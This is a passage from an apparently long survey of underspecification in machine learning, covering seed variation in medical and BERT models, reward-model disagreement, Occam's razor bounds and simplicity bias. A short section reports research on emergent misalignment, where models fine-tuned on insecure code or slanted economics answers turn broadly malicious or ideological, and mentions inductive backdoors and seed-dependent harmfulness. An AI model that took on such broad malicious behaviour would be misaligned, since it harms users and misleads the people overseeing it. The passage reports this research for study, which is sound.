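In one of the medical cases, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, changing only the random starting weights at the fine-tuning stage. They then tested the networks on a type of camera that was absent from the training data. They scored each network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. AUC varied more between networks on the new camera than on the standard test. The new-camera test had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard one, but the extra variation was still statistically significant after accounting for this (p = 0.007). Two of the networks matched predicted risk to actual disease about equally well on the four familiar cameras but differed clearly on the new one.

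The evidence from ten classifiers of skin conditions is weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance would produce, and chance easily explained the results for three of the four types they examined. Only type IV, with 798 images, suggested a systematic difference (p = 0.03), and one such result in four tests could also be due to chance.

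D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, five seeds for each of three designs, to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. These records reflect the hospital's routine as well as the patient's condition. For example, staff usually order blood tests in the morning. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and the networks' scores, which had been close together, spread out. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but mostly at different times or for different patients. Yet a network trained without the time of day did equally well on held-out data. The networks therefore did not need to rely on the time of day, which points to underspecification rather than a structural failure.

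The same thing can happen in a linear model. Polygenic risk scores predict a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants are so closely correlated that researchers cluster them and keep one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure by varying which variants they kept, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The scores performed about equally well on people the study classed as British, but their performance varied far more on the "non-British" group. The rank correlation between the scores' performance in the two groups was only 0.135. The standard way of choosing variants was slightly better than random choice in the British group and no better in the other. Correlated variants pose the same problem as consent and staff status in the clinic's log.

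### A hundred copies of BERT

The clearest experiment on language came a year earlier, when *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. The training data, MNLI, consist of ordinary sentences, and answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first is often correct. On held-out MNLI pairs, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

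The stress test uses sentence pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In each pair below, the first sentence does not imply the second. The pairs are new examples of the constructions McCoy and colleagues used.

| Construction | Example | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse called the driver. / The driver called the nurse. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
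| Prepositional phrase | The nurse by the driver called the cook. / The cook called the driver. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The cook called the nurse who the driver knew. / The nurse called the driver. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The cook called the nurse and the driver. / The nurse called the driver. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The nurse was called by the driver. / The nurse called the driver. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

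Guessing would score 50%. In the last row, all 100 copies failed because the training data and BERT's existing biases led every run to the same wrong rule, whatever the seed. In the other four rows, some seeds produced a model that nearly always used the shortcut, while others produced one that often rejected it.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many local minima that fit the data equally well and are equally easy to reach. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later support from Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that used syntax and those that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. As a remedy, McCoy and colleagues proposed either a stronger inductive bias or training data that cover more constructions.

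All 100 copies shared the same pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a large body of unlabelled text. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating this stage would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while stress test scores varied with both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. A copy that did well on one stress test did not usually do well on others, so choosing a model by one of them would leave most of its other behaviour unchecked.

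D'Amour and colleagues then examined gender stereotypes. Each copy scored how similar pairs of sentences were, which showed whether it treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. They compared the gap between the two scores with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies, although all of them did about equally well on the ordinary test. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different kinds of model. Testing a single copy would therefore reveal little about how prone BERT in general is to stereotypes.

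### Language models since 2025

BERT is small by current standards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a 2025 study, notes that researchers rarely fine-tune large models with several seeds because each run is expensive. The recent evidence is therefore more scattered than that on BERT.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measured how much two models' probabilities for the next word differed. Early in training, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. After about 2,000 steps, the larger models slowly grew alike again, but the smallest ended about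 as far apart as they had started. These trends are averages over all words. The models ended in close agreement on common words and grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they differed more after training than before it.

Seeds can also affect safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each of several models five times on the same data with different seeds, then scored them on a benchmark of harmful requests. Every model became more harmful on average, but the size of the increase varied by seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* describes fine-tuning runs in which only some seeds led a model to extend a pattern correctly to unseen cases, and the training loss did not reflect the difference.

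Some variation between seeds is not underspecification. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that accuracy on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, had a variance of 12.83 across five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. An ordinary held-out test can detect differences of that size, so an engineer could keep the best run.

### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

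Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would like them. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The language model, called the policy in this setting, then learns to produce high-scoring answers. This creates a distribution shift, because the policy's answers grow less like the ones people compared.

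In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer *y*₂ to *y*₁ for prompt *x* is

σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₂) − *r*(*x*, *y*₁)),

where *r* is the reward and σ converts any number to a probability. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt leaves this difference unchanged, so no quantity of comparisons can determine the constant. The ambiguity is harmless for ranking answers to the same prompt, but it matters for anyone who combines scores from several reward models.

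In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) removed this ambiguity with a small penalty and checked whether the rankings still differed. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group of 25, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was at most 1.2 points. But when reward models from different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant.

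Several of the 16 answers may have been about equally good, so disagreement alone does not prove that any reward model chose a bad one. Eisenstein and colleagues found stronger evidence. Reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the chosen answers much lower than the model that chose them did. On the summarisation task, training a policy against one reward model also made the others agree less about the policy's answers. Combining several reward models helped but did not solve the problem, because they all shared some errors.

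*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that differ in more than the seed, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy was nearly identical on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on one of them). When each was used to train the same smaller policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

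Both reward models write out reasons before giving a verdict, so Lai and colleagues checked whether the reasons behind correct verdicts were sound. On the benchmark with those scores, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on poor reasons, such as a preference for bullet points, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. The exact percentages are less certain than the difference in outcome, because another language model supplied the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

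*RewardBench 2* (2025) offers some evidence that the problem is not general. It trained policies with a range of reward models and found similarly good results for all that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on its benchmark. The main exception was when the reward model started from a different base model than the policy, in which case even a top benchmark score often did not help. This could explain part of Lai and colleagues' result, because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy they trained. The appendix of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise reports that different reward models are better for different language models, an interaction that a single accuracy score does not measure.

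A reward model can also inherit values from its base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two bases, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with identical preference data and settings. They then examined how the models scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but the same number did not close the gap with models built on Qwen, a third family. Developers choose a base model deliberately, unlike a seed, but probably seldom for its values.

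### Data that support a narrow lesson and a broad one

Fine-tuning data can be ambiguous even if every run resolves the ambiguity in the same way. For example, samples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be malicious". According to lecture notes from MIT, models fine-tuned on such samples often learn something closer to the broad rule and misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The broad rule can also be political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned models on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers, and found that the models expressed matching political views on subjects far from economics.

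If the seed decided between the two rules, some runs should learn only the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such runs by varying how the learning rate changed during training. According to the conference abstract, they tried 29 schedules, all on one model and one dataset. None combined an equal or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour on other subjects. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning also partly predicted which questions would produce misaligned answers. Both results suggest that pretraining had largely settled the choice.

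Agreement between runs therefore does not show that the examples determined the rule. If the clinic's fifty linear models all started from weights of 0.3 and −0.1, they would all learn the consent rule, and a seed test would show no variation.

The explanation for emergent misalignment is still in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but calls the reason for such broad generalisation an open question. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle. The researchers first found that a few good examples could almost immediately undo the misalignment, then traced most of this apparent recovery to differences in response length. When they made the lengths comparable, they could again push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Response length is a third pattern in the data, alongside the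 narrow and broad rules, and one the researchers had not meant to teach.

### Have scale and pretraining reduced the divergence?

Larger models with more pretraining usually do better on shifted data, but the evidence on whether they diverge less is mixed. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every corruption. On pixelated photographs its accuracy also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points compared with 2.4 for ResNet-50. On altered contrast it varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points compared with 0.8. All the BiT runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the comparison leaves out any divergence that repeating the pretraining would have added.

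Results for language models are also mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models converged more. But the study that fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times did the same with BERT-large, and estimated a standard deviation of 2.08 points on unlimited data, ten times that of BERT-base. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the gap between reward models with different pretraining seeds persisted as size increased from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between the Llama and Gemma families generally grew with model size.

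Pretraining seems to settle part of the choice before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share a starting point and tend to resemble one another, whereas copies with different pretraining seeds can differ systematically. Most developers start from a single pretrained model, so they never see the differences between pretraining seeds. Direct evidence about the largest current models is scarce, since even Eisenstein and colleagues' biggest reward models are small by comparison.

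### When ordinary accuracy is a good guide

Some shifts caused little divergence. Accuracy on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of only 0.002 across ResNet-50 runs, about twice that on the matching ImageNet classes. D'Amour and colleagues found this larger than chance would produce, but it would hardly matter to someone choosing a network. Changes in brightness had a similarly small effect.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) raises a broader objection. It compared many image models across several kinds of shift, including satellite and wildlife photographs, and found that accuracy on shifted data closely followed ordinary accuracy. The pattern held across architectures, training-set sizes and lengths of training. *CNS-Bench* (2025) supports this finding with a newer set of gradually altered images. Larger models lost less accuracy on these images, but the number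 of parameters explained none of the improvement once the researchers accounted for ordinary accuracy.

These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues because the two sets of results come from different comparisons. BiT beats ResNet-50 by about 10 points on ImageNet and by 36 on pixelated photographs, so ordinary accuracy is a good guide for choosing between the two designs. It is almost no help in choosing among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, because their ordinary scores are nearly identical. The correlation also concerns average accuracy, and two models with the same average can still fail on different patients or rely on gender stereotypes to different degrees.

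Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, go further and argue that ordinary accuracy cannot reliably guide the choice of a model for shifted data without additional assumptions. Training and validation examples, they reason, do not constrain predictions outside their distribution, so any link between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data must come from something else, such as the architecture or the kind of shift. Consistent with this, Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. A hospital relying on the correlation would need some labelled cases from the new setting to check whether it holds there.

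## Does the simpler of two equally accurate hypotheses predict better?

When two hypotheses do equally well on the training examples and on held-out cases, the usual choice is the simpler one. The logic learner Popper is designed to find the shortest rules, and most neural networks favour simple functions although nobody explicitly programmed that preference. The three responses to underdetermination first conflict over whether to prefer simplicity. Someone who relies on a network's built-in bias depends on simpler hypotheses being more accurate on new cases. Someone who uses a logic learner depends on this less, because they can change the cost function. Those who would keep several hypotheses doubt that simplicity is a reason to discard any.

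### Two readings of Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. Hocquette and Cropper adopt a distinction that Pedro Domingos drew in 1999 between two versions of it:

- If two hypotheses have the same error on new cases, prefer the simpler one, because simplicity is desirable in itself.
- If two hypotheses have the same error on the training examples, prefer the simpler one, because it will probably have a lower error on new cases.

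Few people dispute the first version. A clinic's staff can check a rule with one condition more easily than a rule with two, and experiments on accuracy can't show that they're wrong to value this. But the first version doesn't help them choose between "consent" and "consent and staff" until they know that both rules do equally well on new requests. The second version is a factual claim about prediction, which Hocquette and Cropper describe as generally incorrect.

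### What the Occam bound guarantees

The main theoretical support for the second version is a 1987 theorem by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. A learner fixes a finite class ℋ of hypotheses before seeing any data, then receives *m* examples drawn independently from one source. A hypothesis is called bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases from that source.

1. A bad hypothesis classifies one random example correctly with a probability below 1 − ε.
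2. It classifies all *m* correctly with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*).
3. ℋ contains at most |ℋ| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is below |ℋ| × e^(−ε*m*).

Setting this last quantity to at most δ and solving for *m* gives

*m* ≥ (ln|ℋ| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis in ℋ that fits them all has an error of at most ε. In the table, ε and δ are both 0.05.

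| Class of hypotheses | Number of hypotheses | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| The functions that the clinic's mode declarations allow | 6 | 96 |
| Rules with ten-bit descriptions | 2¹⁰ | 199 |
| Rules with twenty-bit descriptions | 2²⁰ | 338 |
| All functions of seven yes-or-no inputs | 2¹²⁸ | 1,835 |

Length matters because there are few short descriptions. Only 2¹⁰ strings have ten bits, and each extra bit doubles the size of the hypothesis class and raises the number of examples needed by about 14. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the theorem as closer to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor than one might have thought possible.

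The theorem still does not rank two hypotheses that fit the same examples, because it gives every consistent member of the class the same guarantee. A refined version gives each hypothesis its own upper limit on error. If a hypothesis has a code of *L* bits, and no code is the beginning of another, its error is probably at most (*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/*m*. With 338 examples, the limit is 2.9% for a ten-bit rule and 5.0% for a twenty-bit rule. Because these are only upper limits, the longer rule may well be more accurate.

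The guarantee also no longer applies when the source of the examples changes, because the first step of the proof assumes that the examples come from the same distribution used to define a bad hypothesis. The clinic therefore can't use it to choose between the consent rule and the staff rule for the insurer's requests.

### Small classes of long rules

The proof uses the number of hypotheses in the class but not their length. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) illustrates this with a class of mostly very long rules. All possible classification rules are numbered in some fixed order, and the class contains only those whose number has the form *m*^(*m*^*m*), where *m* is now a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 200 examples, there are 46 such primes. The probability that any of the 46 rules has an error of 5% or more and still fits all 200 examples is at most 46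 × 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Yet the rule for *m* = 7 has a number with almost 700,000 digits, so a program for it would normally be very long.

"Rule number 7^(7^7)" is itself a short description in a language that includes the numbering and exponents, as a defender of the razor could point out. But the members of any small class are short in some language, so "short" in this sense has no particular connection with the number of literals in a rule. The theorem supports choosing a small class in advance, which could be done by limiting the number of literals or by listing fifty rules that experts consider plausible.

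Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* argues that the 1987 theorem does not justify a preference for simplicity, and proves a similar theorem to show it. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) describes Herrmann's result as a claim that equally efficient "Anti-Occam" algorithms could favour the most complex hypotheses. It replies that Herrmann leaves out key elements of Occam algorithms, and that these elements rule out any such counterpart. The note on long programs is sympathetic to much of this reply but maintains that Herrmann's algorithms are well defined. Like the original Occam algorithms, they depend on how one represents the hypotheses.

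If the number of candidates matters more than their length, then confidence in a hypothesis should depend on the search that produced it. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos accepts that the same hypothesis can have different expected errors depending on how a learner arrived at it. A consent rule chosen from two candidates deserves more confidence than the same rule chosen from two million. Two methods that took the search into account significantly improved a rule learner's accuracy.

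Counting hypotheses explains little about how well large networks predict. The seven-input networks from the sampling experiments can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ functions, so the bound requires 1,835 examples, although only 128 different inputs exist. Yet some of those networks predicted well after training on 64. An explanation must consider which functions a network is biased towards, as well as how many it can represent. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the theorist Belkin has proposed "a very pure form of Occam's razor" as the guiding principle for a new theory. That principle would need its own justification, since the older theorem does not provide one.

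### A direct test with logic programs

Theory doesn't settle whether shorter rules predict better, so the question is partly empirical. In July 2026, Hocquette and Cropper published the most direct test so far. They extended Popper to minimise any of seven cost functions and ran it on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including games, drug chemistry, image puzzles and text editing. They set no time limit, so each hypothesis provably had the lowest possible cost on its training data.

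Three of the functions are Error, ErrorSize and MDL. Of the other four, FnFp minimises false negatives and uses false positives only to break ties, FpFn does the reverse, and each has a variant that breaks any remaining ties by size. All four led to less accurate predictions on average than the three in the table.

| Cost function | Mean accuracy on test cases | Domains in which it ranked first, including ties |
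|---|---|---|
| Error | 88% | 7 |
| ErrorSize | 87% | 15 |
| MDL | 83% | 10 |

Error and ErrorSize differ only in the tie-break, so comparing them isolates the effect of preferring short rules. If the second version of the razor were reliable, ErrorSize should have predicted clearly better. But its mean accuracy was one point lower than Error's, and their accuracies had a correlation of 1.00 across domains. In many domains the tie-break made no difference, often because the longer hypotheses contained redundant conditions and covered the same cases as the short ones.

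ErrorSize nevertheless ranked first in more than twice as many domains. The two results are consistent if the tie-break often raises accuracy slightly and occasionally lowers it by more. It raised accuracy by 1% on Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about structures, and by 2% on text-editing tasks, where a short recursive program can replace many special cases. It lowered accuracy by 4% on data about drugs for Alzheimer's disease.

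Hocquette and Cropper found that minimising hypothesis size had a statistically significant effect on synthetic data but not on real-world data. They suggest that people who invent a task tend to build a simple relationship into it, which favours a learner that prefers short rules. On this view, minimising size helps only where it suits the domain. The explanation is plausible, but they also classify 11 of the 13 real-world domains as noisy, compared with one of the 12 synthetic ones, so wrong labels could account for some of the difference.

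The Alzheimer's data do not count simply against short rules. MDL also penalises length, and there it predicted better than every other function, with 71% accuracy. MDL allows an extra training mistake if that saves two literals, whereas ErrorSize uses length only to choose among the rules with the fewest mistakes. In a noisy domain, minimising mistakes first may make the learner fit errors in the labels, and choosing the shortest of the resulting rules does not correct this.

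The penalty's usefulness also depends on the amount of data. On tasks with fewer than ten positive examples, ErrorSize predicted better than Error, as one would expect if the penalty matters most when there is little evidence. MDL did badly on these tasks because they had too few examples to justify a rule, and it learned nothing about faults in a satellite's power system. On tasks with more than 100 positive examples, MDL had the highest accuracy of the seven. These groups contain different tasks, though, so the number of examples may not be the only cause. The text-editing tasks, for example, have only five positive examples each, but they are also unusual in having no negative ones.

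Two features of the design limit what the comparison can show. First, each task came with fixed restrictions on the form of the rules, so even Error selected from hypotheses that somebody had already judged reasonable. Second, the test cases came from a predefined or random split of each dataset, so in most domains they were similar to the training data, where the predictions of rival hypotheses are least likely to differ.

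Earlier work on decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests, had found evidence both for and against preferring simpler hypotheses. Murphy and Pazzani reported in 1993 that, among trees that fit the training data, slightly larger ones often predicted better than the smallest. Esmeir and Markovitch (2007), in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, objected that previous studies had examined too few of the possible trees. They sampled trees that fit the training data for many real-world problems, tested whether size was related to accuracy, and concluded in favour of Occam's razor. Both findings could be right, because accuracy can tend to fall as trees get larger even if the smallest tree is not the most accurate.

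### Networks that use only the simplest feature

The most influential evidence against simplicity in networks came from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). They thought earlier praise for the bias relied on a vague notion of simplicity, so they defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. In their data, each feature was enough to predict the label perfectly. Along one feature, a single cut-off at zero separated the positive and negative cases. Along each of the others, the two classes alternated in five bands, which takes four cut-offs to separate.

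Networks trained on these data used only the simple feature, which has one cut-off. Shah and colleagues found that scrambling all the banded features left the predictions unchanged, while scrambling the simple feature made the networks no better than guessing. The result held with 249 banded features and one simple feature, and across several architectures and optimisers.

They repeated the experiment with images of a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Such a digit-reliant network would classify a truck under a 0 as a car. Either feature accounts for the training labels, so whether that is a mistake depends on what the user wanted, as with the clinic's staff rule.

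In a further experiment, the preference for simple features reduced accuracy even on test data from the same source as the training data. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature unreliable, so that it predicted only 95% of labels, and gave the other features seven bands each. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. Networks of the same kind reached 100% after the researchers removed the simple feature.

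This last result is weaker evidence against the razor than it appears. Suppose a cut-off counts the same as a literal in the MDL formula. A rule based on one of the seven-band features needs six cut-offs and makes no mistakes, so its total is 6. The simple rule needs one cut-off and gets 5% of the examples wrong, so its total is higher when there are more than 100 examples. A learner that minimised this total would have chosen the seven-band rule. The networks behaved more like Aleph, which takes the highest-scoring rule first and then adds others for the remaining examples. They fitted between 98% and 99.9% of the training labels, presumably by memorising many of the cases that the simple feature got wrong.

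A more serious limitation is that the researchers built these datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such studies use partly artificial images because "feature" has no general definition. They define it rigorously, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, argue that simplicity bias can also do harm without any obvious shortcut. A model's accuracy can differ between two groups if one group's examples are more complex for it, even when the training data contain equal numbers of both.

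### How the amount of data changes the answer

Simplicity could also help at one dataset size and do harm at another. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as minimising a total description length, which is a fixed number of bits for the hypothesis plus some bits for each training label. A more predictive hypothesis needs fewer bits per label, so with enough labels its total is shorter than that of a simpler hypothesis, even if the hypothesis itself takes more bits to describe.

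Their images show a handwritten digit, and the task is to say whether it is above or below 5. The digit's colour is a simple but unreliable clue. A watermark at the edge of the image is a very good clue within the training data, but a network must memorise many patterns to use it, and the watermark may mean something different in other data. The table illustrates the theory with invented numbers.

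| Hypothesis relies on | Fixed cost | Cost per label | Total for 500 labels | Total for 5,000 | Total for 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 bits | 0.6 bits | **350** | 3,050 | 30,050 |
| Digit | 500 bits | 0.2 bits | 600 | **1,500** | 10,500 |
| Watermark | 3,000 bits | 0.1 bits | 3,050 | 3,500 | **8,000** |

With few labels, the preference for simplicity leads the model to use the colour shortcut. With a moderate number, it keeps the model from relying on the watermark, but with many labels it no longer does. More data can therefore make a model less reliable after a shift.

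Marty and colleagues tested the two switches in separate experiments, training networks on datasets of different sizes and recording when their reliance moved from one feature to the other. The predicted and observed dataset sizes for these switches had a correlation of 0.976 across all configurations, although the networks changed gradually and the theory predicts a sudden change. The agreement is impressive, but it partly follows from how the researchers measured a feature's complexity. They trained networks on that feature alone and recorded how much excess error the networks made before learning it. "Simple" here means "learnable by such a network from few examples", which is a good basis for predicting what networks will learn but not a standard of simplicity independent of the networks.

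If two equally accurate hypotheses need the same number of bits to encode each label, the difference between their total description lengths stays the same however large the dataset is, so the simpler one always wins. The theory therefore predicts that more training data will make a learner abandon a shortcut only if the shortcut gets some of that data wrong.

### Cases in which a stronger preference helped

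The pessimistic results come mostly from networks trained from random weights on data with a shortcut that the researchers designed. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of OpenAI models pretrained to match images with captions. They strengthened or weakened simplicity bias by smoothing the activation functions in one version and rescaling internal signals in another, then fine-tuned the models on several tasks. Models with a stronger bias were more accurate on shifted data, including photographs from wildlife cameras, while models with a weaker bias were more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to fool that particular model.

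Shah and colleagues had suggested that extreme simplicity bias could explain both poor accuracy after a shift and vulnerability to such attacks, but in CLIP the two problems called for opposite adjustments. Pretraining may explain part of the contrast. Marty and colleagues suggest that exposure to varied data makes complex but dependable features easier to use, so a network that has already learned to recognise animals might treat the animal as a simple clue too.

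The result also depends on how one measures simplicity. Chang and colleagues measured the ratio between a model's responses to low and high frequencies in an image. In one fine-tuned model, this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as they smoothed the activation functions. An older measure, based on how much the output varies as one image turns into another, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. A researcher who used only the older measure would have found no change in simplicity to relate to accuracy.

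Teney and colleagues accept that the usual bias toward simplicity works well on average, but deny that it is best for every task. Accuracy peaked at low complexity on some of their tabular datasets and at high complexity on others. Their search for better activation functions found almost no improvement on image classification. On 22 small algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic, however, networks averaged 19.9% accuracy with ReLU units and 61.5% with an activation function learned from all the tasks together. Mingard and colleagues note that a simplicity bias can also be too strong, which makes complex functions hard to find.

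Teney and colleagues also tried to control which shortcut a network uses, with images that combined a digit and a photograph. An ordinary ReLU network relied on the digit and performed at chance level when only the photograph predicted the label. A different activation function made the network rely more on the photograph. But the researchers found that function using a validation set in which only the photograph was informative, so they had already specified which feature the network should use. After enough further training, the networks again relied mainly on simple features.

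### An experiment on natural shifts

None of these studies compares equally accurate hypotheses on a natural shift. Hocquette and Cropper hold training error constant but mostly test on the same kind of data. Shah and colleagues and Marty and colleagues choose which feature stays reliable, so their experiments show which features networks rely on, but not how often those features are the reliable ones in practice. Chang and colleagues include natural shifts, but they compare whole models with altered internal parts. It is still unknown how often, in real problems where a simple and a complex hypothesis do equally well before a shift, the simple one does better afterwards.

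An experiment to find out would need four steps.

1. Researchers collect tasks with natural shifts, such as a new hospital, a later year or a different set of cameras, without first checking which features survive. Some of Hocquette and Cropper's data would be suitable. Their collection of web pages comes from four academic domains, so a learner could train on three and face the fourth.
2. For each task, they gather many hypotheses with the same training error and nearly the same held-out accuracy. Popper could continue after its first solution and list longer ones as well. For networks, they would vary the seed and the activation function and keep only the models whose scores match.
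3. They choose their measures of simplicity before looking at any shifted data, because the CLIP results show how much depends on the measure.
4. They score every hypothesis on the shifted data and check, within each task, whether the simpler ones did better.

The number of tasks matters more than the number of models, since a thousand networks trained on one dataset all face the same shift. If the simpler hypothesis predicted better in 60% of tasks, researchers would need about 200 independent tasks for an 80% chance of telling this apart from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. Hocquette and Cropper's 25 domains would be far too few.

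If the simpler hypotheses were more accurate in a clear majority of comparisons, that would support the second version of the razor as a rule of thumb for shifts of the kinds sampled. An even split could mean that simplicity is irrelevant, or that it helps on some kinds of task and harms on others. To tell which, the researchers would have to predict whether simplicity would help or harm on new tasks from something observable beforehand, such as the amount of label noise. If they could not, a user would have no reason to expect the simpler hypothesis to be more accurate after a shift, and would need labelled cases from the new setting to choose between the hypotheses.

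## Short rules and smooth functions are different kinds of simplicity

In the CLIP experiments, two measures of simplicity gave different results for the same network. The measures that guide logic learners and neural networks differ more. Logic learners usually prefer rules with fewer literals, while spectral bias makes a network's training favour functions that vary slowly. When two hypotheses fit every example, the one with fewer literals can be the less smooth function, so a logic learner and a network can favour different hypotheses.

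### An even number of conditions, or at least six

Suppose a clinic's form lists eleven conditions for disclosing a patient's record. One possible policy is to disclose the record if an even number of conditions are met, and another is to disclose it if at least six are met. Nobody would adopt the even-number policy, but computer scientists often test learning algorithms on the function behind it, called parity.

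Parity has a short recursive definition. Muggleton, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Meta-interpretive learning*, give it as a grammar for strings of 0s and 1s. In simpler notation, it reads:

- even([]).
- even([0|Rest]) ← even(Rest).
- even([1|Rest]) ← odd(Rest).
- odd([0|Rest]) ← odd(Rest).
- odd([1|Rest]) ← even(Rest).

Here [] is the empty string, and [1|Rest] is a 1 followed by the rest of the string. The five rules have nine literals in total and work for strings of any length. Since the examples only label strings as even or not, the learner must invent the predicate "odd". Muggleton and colleagues list fourteen examples, which cover every string of up to three digits except 110.

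"At least six of the eleven conditions" takes much longer to write if the rules can test only individual conditions. It needs a separate rule for every set of six conditions, and there are 11!/(6! × 5!) = 462 such sets. None is redundant, because for each set, a request could meet those six conditions and no others. At seven literals per rule, the policy takes 3,234 literals in total. A single unit of a neural network can express the same policy with a weight of 1 on each condition and a threshold of 5.5.

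Recursion also shortens this policy. A program can keep count using invented predicates such as "needs five more". Written in the same format as the parity grammar, this program has 15 rules and 29 literals, which is still three times the length of that grammar.

Suppose every past request met 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 conditions, and the clinic granted those that met 6, 8 or 10. Both policies fit these decisions, but they disagree about every request that meets 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 or 11 conditions. A logic learner that can use recursion and minimises literals would choose the even-number policy over the threshold. A single unit cannot represent the even-number policy, so it could learn only the threshold.

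This reversal depends on recursion. Without it, parity needs a rule for each of the 1,024 inputs with an even number of conditions, and each rule must mention all eleven. That makes 12,288 literals, so the threshold would be shorter.

### Rules as sums of products

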